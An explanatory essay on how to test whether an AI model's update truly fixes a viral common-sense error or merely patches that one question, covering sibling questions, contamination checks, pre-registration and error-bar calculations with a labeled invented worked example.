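| Known question | Whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away |
| Reworded copy | The same errand with a van and a car wash around the corner |
| Sibling | "I want to have my winter coat cleaned. It's at home, and the dry cleaner is next to my office. Should I go straight there after work or stop at home first?" |
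| Sibling with the answer reversed | The same, but the user only wants to ask what cleaning the coat would cost |
| Neighboring kind | Whether to carry a new wardrobe home on foot or rent a van |

The right answer to the coat question isn't "drive", so a model that has only learned to recommend driving gains nothing from it.

Testing only with reworded copies would miss much of the effect of training on a known question. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) fine-tuned four small models on 100 published GSM8K problems and left out 100 others for comparison. Relative to the problems left out, accuracy rose by 25 points on the exact wording and by 19 points on rewordings the models had never seen. Comparing the originals with the rewordings would have shown only the 6-point difference. In one model, accuracy rose more on the rewordings than on the originals, so this comparison would have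 suggested no contamination.

Even new questions can be too similar to the ones a model trained on. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. It did not rise on a related test, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance there, so that test may have been too hard to show an improvement. To reduce the problem of similar questions, several people should write siblings from the definition without seeing each other's work. Testing the neighboring kinds then shows how far an improvement extends.

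Li and colleagues added two more versions to each CORE-100 scenario to help explain failures. In a scenario about getting a couch home, one version states that the couch is far too heavy to carry, and the other mentions its light gray cover. Stating the hidden constraint raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 points more than adding an irrelevant clause did. This suggests the model could often use the constraint once the question stated it.

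### Checking and freezing the test

People who didn't write the questions should check every version under the CORE-100 rule, which requires at least four out of five to agree on the answer. Li and colleagues also dropped scenarios whose constraint was open to dispute. One dropped scenario wrongly assumed that household bleach can't chlorinate a pool.

The human baseline should come from a second group of people, because the first group's answers decided which questions stayed in the test. Only 32% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review included a comparison with people. It also helps to report individual scores, not just the average. Leelawat and Griffin's *Watson & Holmes* (2026) did this with a detective game and found that models rose from the bottom quarter of the human group to about the top 5% during 2025.

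The tester then freezes the questions by publishing a hash of the file before the first model run. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one letter, so it lets others check later that the questions have not changed, without revealing them early. The tester should also register a plan that states which models to test, with what settings and how many tries, and which comparison matters most.

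Li and colleagues did both and logged five changes to their plan. In one, they lowered the minimum naturalness rating for scenarios from 4 to 3 out of 5, because the original minimum would have excluded every scenario that met the other criteria. Readers may disagree with the change, but they can see that it was based only on human ratings, not on how models performed.

The tester can publish a few families as examples but should keep the rest private. Testing a closed model sends the questions to the company that runs it, so the tester should leave some of the private families unused until the next version.

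### Running both versions

Companies sometimes retire an old version soon after an update, so the tester has to collect its answers while it is still available. The tester should send both versions the same prompts through the developer interface, without a system prompt or tools.

Test settings can affect results more than the update being tested. Opoku and Banahene first limited answers to 320 tokens, which cut off 30% of those from Qwen2.5-7B. When they allowed 768 tokens and accepted another answer format, the model's score on the published GSM8K problems rose from 71% to 93%. Reasoning can also hide a change. Kaplan found that a model trained on medical advice that was up to three-quarters harmful behaved like one trained on correct advice as long as it reasoned before answering, but the change was clear with reasoning off. A tester should therefore run the test with reasoning on and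 off and report the results separately.

Kaplan also recommends comparing two sets of answers from the same version of a model. They should differ only by chance, and a larger difference means something is wrong with the procedure. Trying several prompts helps too. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that the usual error bars leave out variation caused by the choice of prompt and grader, and that adding questions doesn't reduce this variation.

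### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company updates its model weeks after a question goes viral. A tester has 100 families of sibling questions. Each family covers one situation and contains four wordings of the question and four of its reversed version. The old and updated models each answer every wording ten times and the viral question 100 times.

| Share of correct answers | Old version | New version | Change |
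|---|---|---|---|
| Known question | 10% | 95% | +85 points |
| Siblings | 15% | 40% | +25 points |
| Siblings with the answer reversed | 90% | 85% | −5 points |

The known question gained 85 points and its sibling questions gained 25, so 60 points of the known question's improvement are specific to it.

The reversed siblings show whether the 25-point gain reflects better judgment. The old version chose the cautious action in 15% of cases where the constraint applied and 10% where it didn't, a selectivity of 5 points. The new version chose it in 40% and 15%, a selectivity of 25 points, so most of the gain reflects better judgment. If the new version had instead chosen the cautious action in 35% of the reversed siblings, lowering its score on them to 65%, selectivity would still be 5 points and the model would only have become more cautious in general.

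This model has a patch and a modest general improvement on this kind of error, but it still gets 60% of the siblings wrong.

#### How certain is the result?

To measure the uncertainty in the average gain, the tester calculates the gain for each of the 100 families and the standard deviation of those gains. If the standard deviation is 30 points, the standard error of the average is 30 / √100 = 3 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 19 to 31 points.

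For the known question, the standard error of the gain comes from the 100 tries with each version:

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 100 + 0.95 × 0.05 / 100) ≈ 0.037, or 3.7 points.

Combining the two gives √(3² + 3.7²) ≈ 4.8 points for the difference of 60, and an interval of about 51 to 69.

Each version gave 100 × 4 × 10 = 4,000 answers to the siblings, but the tester can't treat them as independent. A model that fails to infer that the coat has to be at the dry cleaner will probably fail most tries at all four wordings, so those 40 answers are mostly evidence about one situation. Treating all 4,000 as independent would give the new version's 40% score a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 4,000), or 0.8 points. If the families' scores have a standard deviation of 33 points, the correct standard error is 33 / √100 = 3.3 points, about four times as large.

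Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that also works when families differ in size. If SE₀ is the standard error that treats all *n* answers as independent, *s*ᵢ is the score of answer *i* and *s̄* is the average, then

SE² = SE₀² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different answers from the same family. The more the answers in a family agree, the larger the sum. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, this correction tripled the standard error. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that handles such calculations.

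Repeating each question reduces the variance of the score, but only to a limit. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, asking each question twice instead of once reduces the variance by a third, four tries reduce it by half, and unlimited tries would reduce it by only two-thirds. After the first few tries, adding new families is a better use of the budget, but measuring consistency with pass^k still requires repeated tries.

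The interval of 51 to 69 doesn't show that anyone trained the model on the known question. Models improve unevenly, so a few siblings may also have gained 85 points or more. The known question's gain is unusual if only two or three of the 100 did, but if 20 did, it may be one of the questions that the new version happened to master. Repeating the comparison with several famous questions, each with its own siblings, would give much stronger evidence.

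### What would spoil the comparison

The siblings may be harder than the known question. *ConStat* (2024) shows that comparing plain averages produces false alarms when two sets of questions differ in difficulty, and it corrects for this by using other models as a reference. In the invented example, the old version's similar scores of 10% and 15% are somewhat reassuring, but they don't guarantee that an improved model would find both equally easy.

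For a viral question, good reference models are those released before it spread. If two of these models also differ by 85 points on the viral question and by 25 on the sibling questions, training on the viral post can't explain the larger gap on the viral question.

Rewording can change the difficulty too. Opoku and Banahene cite a study by Xiao and Cheng in which models that hadn't been trained on HellaSwag scored about 21 points higher on its original questions than on paraphrases. To measure this effect, Opoku and Banahene wrote private control questions, each in three versions: one to stand in for the original and two rewordings. They had only 60 controls for math and 40 for science, which left wide margins of error. They recommend using at least as many controls as test questions.

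If the siblings are already public, or the new version trained on very similar questions, its score on the siblings rises partly because of that training, and the tester makes the opposite mistake of taking a patch for a general repair. Searching the web for each sibling before the test catches exact copies but not questions that use the same idea.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

Test builders often keep only the questions that current models get wrong, as Kelly and colleagues did for Humanity's First Exam. This makes a test harder but biases comparisons over time.

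Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 questions correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are random. A tester asks each question once and keeps the 100 or so that the model gets wrong. The model's score on this new test is 0%, but if the tester asks it the same questions again, it will get about 90% right. A new version that is no better would also score about 90% and seem much improved. Real errors tend to repeat, so the effect is usually smaller, but it still lowers the first score and exaggerates later gains. Adversarial filtering, which automates the selection, has the same drawback.

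The bias can also inflate scores. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) shows that a developer who tries several setups, picks the one with the best score and reports that score will usually overstate how good the setup is.

Choosing questions because models fail them also selects defective questions. *MMGist* (2026) tested 12 models on 23,250 questions about images. All 12 models failed 695 of them, and manual checks found that 27.8% of those were defective, for example because the official answer was wrong.

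The number of failures people have collected can't show how common an error is, because it depends on how hard they looked. Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that collecting examples that models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark.

Failures are still a good way to discover a kind of error worth testing, but the test should use fresh questions written afterwards and keep every one that passes the human checks, however models do on it. Kaplan did this after the preliminary run, writing new questions for the two kinds of behavior that had shifted most and reporting only the results from those questions. It is also a finding if the models answer nearly all the new questions correctly.

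### Looking for the question in the training data

*OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool for fully open models that matches passages in an OLMo model's answer against all 3.2 billion documents the model trained on. If the answer to a known question repeats a forum post about that question, the tool can find the post, but the match doesn't prove that the post caused the answer.

For the leading models, outside researchers can only search the web pages that training data often includes. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) searched 46 terabytes of text for questions from 24 well-known tests, cutting each question into overlapping 50-character pieces and counting how many appeared. Twelve of the tests had noticeable overlap, which reached 40% for SQuAD, a reading test. Most of the contaminated questions appeared with the correct answer.

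This method finds only literal copies. Spiesberger and colleagues instead searched by meaning, covering all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. They found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the CodeForces competition problems. None of the standard filters that developers use to remove test questions caught more than 6.5% of these equivalents. They also found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team has since fixed this.

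Many of the MBPP matches are probably unavoidable, because tasks such as flattening a nested list appear in any large collection of code. But even rare matches can raise scores. When the researchers fine-tuned models on data in which only 4 in 10,000 items were reworded MuSR questions, roughly the natural rate they had estimated, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher on other MuSR questions.

#### Marked files and statistical tests

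A test builder can make contamination easier to detect by adding a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, to every test file. Developers can filter files that contain it out of their training data, and a model that can reproduce it was almost certainly trained on one. Bean and colleagues recommend canary strings along with private questions. But the string helps only if people copy it with the question. Someone who posts a puzzle on Reddit will leave it out, and nobody can add one to the existing copies of a question that has already gone viral.

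Other methods look for statistical signs that a model was trained on a particular text. Opoku and Banahene describe one that checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a test's questions in their published order than in a shuffled order. This can show that a model was trained on the test file, but it doesn't work for a single viral question, which has no order. They also cite a survey's finding that methods for guessing whether a particular text was in the pretraining data can do no better than chance.

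One proposed method compares a model's answers to original questions and to rewordings. It needs only right-or-wrong scores, so it works on closed models. In simulations with 200 math problems, it detected a ten-point advantage for the original wording in about 95% of cases and a five-point advantage about half the time. When the result also had to hold after allowing for the effect of rewording itself, the method detected the ten-point advantage only 5% of the time. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a model has no such advantage.

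*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for signs of such training across the industry. It compares models' results on benchmarks that leading companies report with their results on benchmarks the companies don't report. It finds no statistically significant evidence that companies optimize for the ones they report. This finding doesn't rule out a small effect or cover viral questions, which companies rarely report scores on.

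### How often errors happen in ordinary use

Even a well-built set of sibling questions can't measure how often users get bad advice, because the tester chose the situations. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used complete real-world tasks. There seems to be no published estimate of how often leading assistants make common-sense errors in everyday conversations.

To produce one, a company or research group would need a random sample of real conversations, collected with the users' permission. Reading them all would be inefficient. If one conversation in 1,000 asked for advice on a problem with a hidden constraint, and the model got 5% of those wrong, readers would find about one error per 20,000 conversations.

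It would take less work to have a program pick out conversations about errands and similar decisions, and then have people read a random sample of them. If they read 2,000 relevant conversations and the error rate was 5%, the estimate would be accurate to about one percentage point. They would also have to read some of the conversations the program rejected, to see how many relevant ones it missed.

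Real conversations are also hard to use as evidence. People reading the transcripts often can't tell whether advice was wrong, because they don't know where the user's car was. Users may also avoid questions they expect a chatbot to get wrong, which would make the error look rarer than it is. Only the companies that run the assistants have large, representative samples of these conversations.

### What outsiders can't find out

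In the worked example, nobody outside the company can tell without the training data whether the known question's extra 60 points came from deliberate training or from web pages about the question. The siblings' 25-point gain is just as hard to explain. A tester can be sure that the siblings weren't on the public web, but not that they were new to the model.

Someone with access to the training data could check whether it included the question, but not how much the question affected the model's answer. Measuring that would require training the model again without the question, which only the company could do for a leading model. Searching the data costs much less, so a company that says it has fixed an error could publish how many copies and close variants of the question it found, and at which stage of training they were used.
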